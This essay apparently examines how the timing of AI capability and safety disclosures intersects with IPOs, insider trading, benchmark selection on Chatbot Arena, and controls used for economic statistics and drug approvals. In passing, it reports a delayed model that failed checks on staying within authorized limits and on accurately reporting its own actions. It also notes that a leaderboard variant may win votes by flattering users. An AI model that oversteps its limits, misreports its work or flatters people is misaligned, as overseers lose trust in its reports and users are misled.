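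An executive who holds back a bad result and then sells shares is trading on material nonpublic information, which is illegal. A preset trading plan doesn't solve this problem. Since 2023, insiders have had to act in good faith after adopting one, and the SEC intended this requirement to cover changing the timing of company news to suit a planned sale.

### Who gains from the date

Choosing when to reveal a result benefits developers most while they are raising money. Anthropic's offering brought in $81.3 billion, so a 1% higher price would have brought in about $813 million more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that existing holders who sell in an offering keep the proceeds from their own shares, so some of the gain from a higher price goes to individuals and funds.

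After a listing, existing holders usually have to wait 90 to 180 days before selling most of their shares, according to Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*. If Anthropic's waiting period is typical, it will end between mid-February and mid-May 2027, and many employees will want good news just before then.

A developer that stays quiet while a rival launches may lose contracts, because business customers have limited budgets for AI. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at Notre Dame's business school, made this point in a CNBC report relayed by IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). He said developers keep reminding customers that they are innovating at least as fast as everyone else.

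A report published on launch day will get far more attention than one published a month later, which gives evaluators a reason to cut testing short. But an evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill to keep its access is tempted to delay a bad result until reporters have moved on. Sometimes the developer controls the date, as OpenAI did with the news that it had sponsored the FrontierMath benchmark.

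Elections, budget votes and trade talks can give officials a reason to time the release of a capability result. In September 2025 CAISI published an unflattering comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited President Trump's AI plan for the work. The center later stopped publishing its research. Officials clearly care which results come out, but there is no good evidence that anyone chose a date for political reasons. British civil servants hold back many announcements in the weeks before an election, which limits politically timed releases but could also delay a warning about a model.

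### Launches before a listing and beside rivals

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, ten days before its shares began trading. Reuters' *Anthropic Launches Powerful New Models Ahead of Wall Street Debut* (2026) reported the company's claim that the models were up to 30% faster than the previous versions and cost 20% less. Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* reported that Anthropic set a price range for its shares the day after the announcement, hoping to raise about $61 billion.

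This looks like good timing, but Anthropic launches models so often that it could easily be a coincidence. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, a rough source, counted 16 Anthropic releases in 180 days. Some came in pairs, so suppose they fell on ten separate dates, scattered at random. The chance that at least one would fall within a given ten-day period is

1 − (170 ÷ 180)^10 ≈ 44%.

In late September, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A simple fundraising motive wouldn't explain this. According to *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model had missed its thresholds for staying within its authorized limits and for reporting clearly what it had done. This is decent evidence that a developer will publish bad news at an awkward time. But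 people were expecting the model, so OpenAI had to explain its absence, and Jain also said the model was much better at complex reasoning. Some bank analysts thought the delay made commercial sense, given what an accident could cost.

Launches by rivals do tend to come close together:

- On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026).
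- From September 1 to 3, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models.
- On September 22, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, noted that these were their first releases since both had called for a slowdown.
- On October 7, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI added a new interface to GPT-6, as 吕 (2026), in *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新*, reported.

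Sam Altman's explanation for the early September cluster was partly that everyone was back from summer vacation. That is less silly than it sounds, because a shared calendar can bunch launches together without anyone reacting to a rival. Chance can too. The tracker counted 32 OpenAI releases in the same 180 days, which contain about 129 weekdays. If OpenAI launched on 20 of those weekdays and Anthropic on ten, chosen independently, they would share

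20 × 10 ÷ 129 ≈ 1.6

dates on average. The reports above describe two in that period. The February launches are more suspicious, since sharing a day is much easier than sharing a few minutes, though less so if both companies like to announce things at the same hour of the morning.

The leaderboard records from November 2024 are better evidence that developers keep models ready to release in response to a competitor. A Google model took first place on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, on November 14. OpenAI took first place on November 20, and Google regained it the next day with another model. Google could not have developed and tested that model in a day, so it must have had it ready.

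### Picking the best score on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that Google could do this because some developers were testing many versions at once. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

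1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) ÷ 400)),

where *A* and *B* are the two scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

Developers could test unreleased models on Arena under code names, see the scores privately and publish only the one they liked. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images.

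Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's ability, because every score includes some luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model, and luck gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what Arena's error ranges imply. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between the two scores. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulations are less useful because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for testing 20 in another.

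LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulation's results depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. LMArena estimates that a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of the time. LMArena also attributes the 17-point gap between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, because their error ranges overlap.

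LMArena is right that new votes eventually remove the effect of luck. They don't remove real differences between versions, and LMArena thinks they shouldn't, because a good test helps a developer find its best model. This could be harmful if the winning version gets its votes by flattering visitors rather than by being more capable. Reporters also write about a launch on the day it happens, before many new votes have come in, and investors read those articles.

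In the Llama 4 launch, for example, the impressive score came from a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena also said it was adding the version available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that any developer can test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew they could submit several. Both sides have interests in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though LMArena says it had tested more unreleased models for Cohere than for OpenAI or xAI. LMArena depends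 on developers to supply the models it ranks, and it announced a $100 million funding round within about a month of the dispute.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time, but Arena has accepted neither proposal. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can still test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. Arena now marks scores from votes cast before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But if a model is already public, nobody can stop a test once it begins, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

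### Safety reports that arrive late

Developers have sometimes released a model first and its safety report later. In 2025, OpenAI published the system card for its deep research tool 23 days after launching it. Google took about three weeks to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental at the time, and xAI took about six weeks for Grok 4. Customers and reporters formed their first opinions of these models without the safety results. The delays could equally have come from a shortage of staff or a wish to avoid bad headlines, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing when the tests finished.

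California's SB 53 has since removed much of this freedom. Large developers must publish a report on a new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, by the time they deploy it. Because the deadline depends on deployment, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model it uses only internally doesn't have to tell the public. It must, however, regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use.

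### When a company has to speak

US securities law doesn't require a company to publish news just because investors would want it. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court said that silence isn't misleading unless there is a duty to disclose. In 2024, it confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* that a pure omission doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Half-truths do violate it, so if Anthropic says that a model passed its safety tests, it can't leave out an important test that the model failed.

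Listed companies must report certain events to the SEC on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The list includes a chief executive's departure and a serious cyberattack on the company, but not a capability result. Regulation FD applies only if a company tells some investors before others.

Nasdaq's rules go further than the law by requiring listed companies, including Anthropic, to publish material information promptly except in unusual circumstances. But a company can wait if it can keep the information secret and has a good business reason, and investors generally can't sue over a breach. Nasdaq could delist a company for breaking the rule, but it is very unlikely to delist Anthropic for publishing a test score late.

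By contrast, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. The company can delay only if publishing would harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information secret, and the information doesn't contradict what the company last said on the subject. The last condition took effect in June 2026. Britain still uses an older version, under which the delay must not be likely to mislead the public.

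A company that delays disclosure must record when the information first existed, when it decided to wait and who made the decision, and it must tell its regulator about the delay once it publishes. An investigator could compare those dates with the company's share sales. These rules mostly don't apply to American developers, because they cover only companies that have requested or approved trading of their securities in Europe. If a German exchange lists Anthropic's shares on its own initiative, that doesn't make Anthropic subject to the rules.

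### Promotion before a listing, and awards before good news

US law restricts what a company can say while it prepares to sell shares to the public. The rules are strictest before it publicly files its registration statement, when even publicity designed to build interest in the shares can count as an illegal offer, which lawyers call *gun-jumping*. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft in June in a few sentences under Rule 135, which permits little more than the basic facts of a planned offering. It filed publicly on October 26. After a public filing, a company can make spoken offers and circulate a preliminary prospectus.

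These limits don't stop product launches. Another SEC rule lets a company keep publishing ordinary factual information for its customers, as long as it has done so regularly. Anthropic could therefore release new Claude models during the listing process, but its executives would have been unwise to add that a benchmark score meant the shares were underpriced. Because the rule favors regularity, a developer that launches every few weeks has more freedom to launch just before its listing than one that launches once a year.

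Hiding bad news before a listing is riskier. Investors can sue if omitting a material fact from the prospectus makes its other statements misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A serious failure on a safety test could easily be such a fact.

A board can also reward executives by granting shares just before good news, a practice called *spring-loading*. Suppose a board grants an executive $10 million of shares at today's price, knowing that a strong model will come out tomorrow and lift the price by 10%. The grant is effectively worth $11 million, but the company reports $10 million. This isn't an ordinary insider trading case, because the shares came from the company and not from an outside seller.

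The best-known recent example is Eastman Kodak, which granted its chief executive options on 1.75 million shares on July 27, 2020, a day before news of a planned $765 million government loan. The share price rose from $2.62 to $33.20 in two days. Lawyers hired by Kodak's board found that nobody had broken the law, but criticized how the company had handled the grants. A court in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has ruled that directors can breach their duties if they time grants this way to get around limits that shareholders approved.

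The SEC now makes listed companies explain how they time option grants. They must also list any options granted to top executives between four business days before and one business day after certain SEC filings that contain material news. At an AI developer, this list would miss a lot, because it leaves out ordinary grants of shares and because a developer can announce a model in a blog post without filing anything. Granting shares on the same dates every year would be a simpler protection, provided the developer doesn't move its launches to suit those dates.

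### Telling a good reason from a selfish one

There are often good reasons to delay revealing a capability result. A model may have found flaws that software makers need time to fix, testing may be unfinished, or a government may ask for time, as with the encryption findings that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives the first reason some formal support. It considers a developer that can release a model to everyone at once or to defenders first. Releasing to defenders first leaves attackers one generation behind. Defenders benefit from that lead, and would gain nothing if both sides improved equally.

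The model also suggests how to check a developer's stated reason for a delay. If the delay is meant to help defenders, defenders should be using the AI model during it, and the delay should end once they have fixed the flaws or attackers can get something as good elsewhere. Records could similarly support or undermine the other reasons.

| Reason given for delay | Record that would support it | Record that would raise doubts |
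| --- | --- | --- |
| Security fixes | Dated reports to software makers, dates of patches | The developer waits for weeks after the last patch, until a share sale |
| Unfinished testing | A test plan written beforehand, with results dated during the delay | Nobody runs any tests during the delay |
| Government request | A dated request from a named agency, with a date for review | The developer asked the agency to make the request |

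Some of these dates would be easy to publish. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes tracking four for each model: when the developer announces it, when people can use it online, when they can download it, and when particular groups actually use it. The first three can differ even for open models. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online on the day it announced the model and released the weights 11 days later. Detecting self-interested timing would also require the date of the first important result and any share sales or awards involving the people who chose the release date.

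Developers could prove that they had a result by a certain date without revealing it. They would run the report through a *hash function*, which turns any file into a short code, and publish the code that day. When the report came out, anyone could check that it produced the same code. If the report were just a score, the developer would need to add random text before running the function, because an outsider could otherwise try every score from 0 to 100 until one matched. The developer would also have to release every report whose code it had published, or it could publish codes for 27 results and reveal only the best one.

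Fixing the publication date in advance would reduce disputes over timing. Before testing, an evaluator could agree to publish 30 days after its last test, or on launch day if that comes first, and to extend the deadline only for a reason it records at the time. Neither the evaluator nor the developer could then hold the result for a funding round or an election. The drawback is that everyone would know the date in advance, so a tester who wanted to trade on the result would know how long to hold the position.

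## How other fields control early knowledge

National statistics agencies announce in advance exactly when they will publish inflation figures. Until then, the few people who have seen a figure could profit by trading on it. Drug regulators and security researchers also get early access to information that moves share prices. These fields have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers have. Their best evidence supports giving fewer people early access, but nobody has properly tested whether bans on owning shares reduce trading.

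### Economic statistics

Many American agencies let reporters study a statistic before publication in a *lock-up*, a secure room where they can't communicate with anyone outside until the release time. Reporters get 30 to 60 minutes inside, which helps them write accurate stories. Some organizations instead use an *embargo*, sending reporters the statistic electronically and asking them not to pass it on.

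*Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) describes several failures of the Labor Department's lock-up. A wire service transmitted data early by accident, someone used a phone, and news organizations installed computers that the department couldn't check. One outlet turned out to be in the business of sending data to financial firms over fast connections. The department ended its lock-ups in 2020.

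To look for early trading, the researchers studied stock index and Treasury futures around 30 kinds of US announcement from January 2008 to March 2014. They measured the news in each release as

surprise = (published figure − median forecast) ÷ standard deviation of that gap.

Twenty of the announcements moved prices. For nine of them, prices began to drift in the direction of the surprise about 30 minutes before the announcement, and this drift made up about 40% of the total price change. The researchers estimate that traders who bet the right way made $184 million in the two markets over about six years.

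Drift was more common where security was looser. Prices drifted before four of the 13 announcements released under strict federal guidelines and before five of the seven others. But leaks by reporters can't explain all of it, because the Institute for Supply Management gave reporters no early access and prices still drifted before both of its surveys. Skilled forecasting may explain some of the drift. The researchers found that a private dataset of online prices helped predict official inflation figures, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) links early price moves to forecasts that anyone could have made from public information.

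Britain is a better test because it changed its rules. Ministers, their advisers and other officials used to get major statistics 24 hours early to prepare their comments. Ten or 11 people had early access to GDP figures from 2006 to 2009, and about 50 did by 2015. On July 1, 2017, the Office for National Statistics ended this access, except for people who need a figure to make a decision in the public interest.

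Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, compared trading in pound-dollar futures before and after the change, using data from 2012 to 2019. Four official announcements moved the pound. Before the change, prices drifted ahead of three of them (retail sales, consumer prices and industrial production), and the drift averaged 42% of the total move. After the change, the drift across all four fell by about 94%, and the price reaction at release grew by 32%.

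Two private business surveys that officials had never seen early showed no drift before the change, and the reaction to their release shrank afterward. A general change in the currency market is therefore an unlikely explanation. The researchers also found no significant change after the Brexit referendum.

The study doesn't identify any trader, and it covers only about 30 releases of each figure after the change. One of the researchers, Alessio Sancetta, also had some interest in the result, because a case study for REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, credits his earlier work with helping to bring the change about. Still, the study is good evidence that the figures were leaking through officials' early access. If skilled forecasters had caused the drift, they could have kept forecasting after July 2017.

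Britain kept its secure briefing rooms for reporters, so briefing reporters in a guarded room seems to leak much less than giving 50 officials early access. Shortening the officials' access from 24 hours to one hour might not have been enough, because the price drift became clear only in the last 30 minutes before release. An informed trader has good reason to wait, since other news can move the price in the meantime.

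### Drug approvals

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the maker's share price can jump. The company's staff and the agency's reviewers often know the decision before it is announced. For about half of new drugs, a committee of outside experts also advises the FDA, and its members get confidential reports about a month before they meet. The FDA publishes the reports the day before the meeting and usually makes its final decision months later.

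The FDA's main control is a ban on owning shares. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited financial interests applicable to employees of the Food and Drug Administration* generally bars employees, their spouses and their minor children from having a financial interest in a "significantly regulated organization". The FDA's *Fact Sheet* defines this, for an established company, as one that gets at least 10% of its sales from FDA-regulated products. The ban applies even to employees who never work on that company's products, so it is much stricter than the general federal rule, which mostly keeps people away from matters that affect their investments.

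Employees can still own diversified funds and keep pensions from former employers. Those whose jobs don't require financial disclosure can also hold up to $15,000 in one regulated company, if holdings in such companies make up less than half of their family's portfolio. Special government employees are exempt from the ban, and the outside experts on committees usually have that status.

Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, evaded these rules from July 2006 to March 2011. He read confidential files in the agency's drug-tracking system and traded on them through accounts in other people's names. Courthouse News' *FDA Chemist Accused of Inside Trading* reports that the SEC found seven such accounts, including one in the name of his 84-year-old mother in China. Liang also had to file a financial disclosure form every year, and the one he signed in February 2010 left out about $1,040,000 of trading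 profits from the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012).

Investigators caught Liang, an FDA chemist, by monitoring his trades and his computer, where they installed software on January 6, 2011, to capture images of his screen. According to the complaint described in the Department of Justice's *FDA Chemist and Son Charged with Trading on Inside Information*, he opened a document on January 18 that recommended approving the antidepressant Viibryd. Within minutes, accounts that he and his son controlled bought 4,875 shares in its maker. They eventually held 48,875 shares and made more than $379,000 when the FDA announced the approval on January 21. Liang pleaded guilty, forfeited $3.7 million and received a five-year prison sentence.

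The ban and the disclosure forms did little to stop someone willing to lie, although they may have deterred others. The ban also serves to keep honest reviewers from having a stake in their own decisions, which Liang's case doesn't test.

Several studies have looked for early trading in options, which let traders make large bets with little money. *Informed Options Trading Before FDA Approves Drugs May Be Growing Problem* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarizes a study by Zekun Wu, Paul Borochin and Joseph Golec of 319 FDA committee meetings over about 20 years. Unusually heavy options trading preceded about 32% of the meetings, or roughly 102. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary meetings, chance would account for only about 16. The trades also tended to predict whether the committee would support the drug.

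Public excitement can raise trading before a meeting because everyone knows the date. But the researchers also found a smaller increase around the dates when the company and the FDA wrote their confidential reports. The public didn't know those dates, so this increase is harder to explain without leaks.

Bohmann and Patel (2022), in *Informed options trading prior to FDA announcements*, found a similar pattern in the five days before 352 approvals and related announcements. A trader who bought call options, which gain value when a share rises, and sold them the day after the news would have made about 15%. An outsider couldn't have counted on that return, because the sample leaves out drugs the FDA rejected. The link between early trading and the later price move was stronger at companies with weak governance, which suggests that some of the leaks came from companies rather than the FDA.

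By contrast, *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* detected no insider trading before large drug companies announced trial results. Both findings can be true, because one drug matters less to a large company and the committee study found much more unusual trading at small companies.

None of these studies shows how well the ownership ban works. Most people with early knowledge of a drug don't work for the FDA, so the ban doesn't cover them. Bohmann and Patel describe the head of a printing firm who learned of an approval because his firm had to prepare the marketing materials. He made about $80,000 on options. Pink Sheet's *Insider Trading Bull's-Eye* mentions Gordon Johnston, a former FDA official who, according to the SEC, tricked an old colleague into sharing information and passed it to a hedge fund. In June 2026 the SEC charged a former investment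 analyst with trading on secrets about at least 12 healthcare companies, allegedly learned through an employer that invested in the industry (SEC, 2026).

### Security researchers who trade on what they find

In 2016, the cybersecurity company MedSec profited from information it had found itself, whereas Liang had traded on information that belonged to other people. MedSec had examined pacemakers and other heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and concluded that hackers could attack them. Security researchers usually tell the maker first and allow time for a fix, often about 90 days. MedSec instead took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specializes in short selling.

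Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and published the claims on August 25. MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back* (2016) reports that St. Jude was not notified beforehand. MedSec had a financial arrangement with Muddy Waters, according to Insurance Journal (2016), and reportedly stood to earn more if the trade did well.

The Lincoln Daily News reported that St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day, closed down 5% and were still down 3% two weeks later. Someone who had shorted $100,000 of the shares the day before and bought them back at the close would have made about $5,000. The fall might have been larger if Abbott Laboratories hadn't already agreed to buy the company for about $85 a share.

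*Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016) reported that University of Michigan researchers found the report flawed and said it didn't prove that the weaknesses existed. St. Jude sued, accusing the two firms of making false statements to manipulate its share price. But in January 2017 the FDA confirmed that a hacker could take over the devices' wireless network and change a pacemaker's commands, according to the Star Tribune's *FDA says St. Jude heart devices vulnerable to hacking* (2017). A government advisory now on CISA's website credits MedSec with finding a flaw in the home transmitter, a flaw St. Jude had by then fixed. Abbott, which had completed its purchase of St. Jude, later settled the lawsuit, according to Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017).

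The central warning was true despite MedSec's financial motive, but that motive gave MedSec a reason to exaggerate, and to surprise investors instead of warning St. Jude privately. The FDA's confirmation and the fix came 137 days after Muddy Waters told the public, including any hackers, that the devices were vulnerable.

Insider trading law offers little protection here, because MedSec and Muddy Waters hadn't taken the information from anyone who trusted them. Laws against fraud and market manipulation would apply if they had knowingly lied, but the case settled before a court ruled on St. Jude's claims. The main control is the professional custom of telling the manufacturer first, which researchers can ignore.

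### What carries over to AI testing

| Control | Experience elsewhere | Main difficulty in AI testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending early access | Price drift fell by about 94% in Britain | Evaluators can't test a model without access |
| Secure room | Some breaches in the US; little sign of leaks in Britain after 2017 | Tests often last days or weeks |
| Ownership ban | Removes an obvious conflict; Liang evaded it, and nobody has measured its effect on trading | A capability can affect almost any industry |
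| Monitoring of files and trades | Helped convict Liang, but only after nearly five years | Investigators must guess which assets to check |
| Telling the maker first | Voluntary, and MedSec didn't do it | Binds only people who have agreed to it |

Britain's rule on officials is the easiest to copy. Government testers and officials who must decide whether a model is safe to export need early access to do their jobs, but officials who only want to prepare a comment can wait. If each person on a briefing list independently had a 1% chance of leaking, cutting the list from 50 people to 10 would lower the chance of at least one leak from about 40% to about 10%.

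A secure room is less useful for evaluating AI models, because testing lasts for days and evaluators leave each night. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company published its results, about 2,000 times as long as a 30-minute lock-up. A room could still work for a short briefing on the final results, or for reporters who need an hour to read a long system card before a launch.

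Developers also lack the fixed release calendar that makes statistics easier to protect. Everyone knows when an inflation figure will come out, so only the number is secret. A new model's release date is often secret too, and people can bet on it. The Commerce Department's testing center can't set developers' launch dates, but it could publish its own findings on the same day each month. A delay would then be obvious, and exchanges would know when to watch for unusual trades.

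In both statistics and drug regulation, the clearest signs of informed trading came shortly before the news. AI developers should therefore pay as much attention to people who learn the launch date in the final week as to those who saw the first test scores. That includes the agency that makes the launch video, which is in much the same position as the printing firm. Any trading ban should last until the results are public, even for testers who finished work weeks earlier.

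The FDA's ownership ban would need a different definition for AI. A technology company with $30 billion of AI model sales out of $400 billion in total would fall below the FDA's 10% threshold, at 7.5%, so the ban would not cover it. A list of named developers and their main chip and cloud suppliers would work better. It would remove the clearest conflicts, but a tester could still short a software company that the new model threatens. Extending the ban to every company that AI might affect would leave testers with little besides broad funds, whereas FDA staff can avoid drug shares and still invest in most of the stock market.

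For those other companies, testers could ask permission before each trade, and their employer could keep a record of who opened which results. These records help most when a trade follows quickly, as Liang's did, but an AI tester might wait six weeks and then trade shares in any of several hundred companies. If investigators checked 500 companies with a test that wrongly flags 1% of them, they would expect five false alarms for each model launch. A tester's own trading records would narrow the search, unless the tester used someone else's account.

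Contracts like OpenAI's, which let testers use confidential information only for the test, can stop a tester from doing what MedSec did. They don't bind someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a public model through an ordinary account, and that person could short the developer's shares before publishing. AI may also make MedSec's approach cheaper to use in other industries, since a short seller can now use a model to search many companies' products for flaws.
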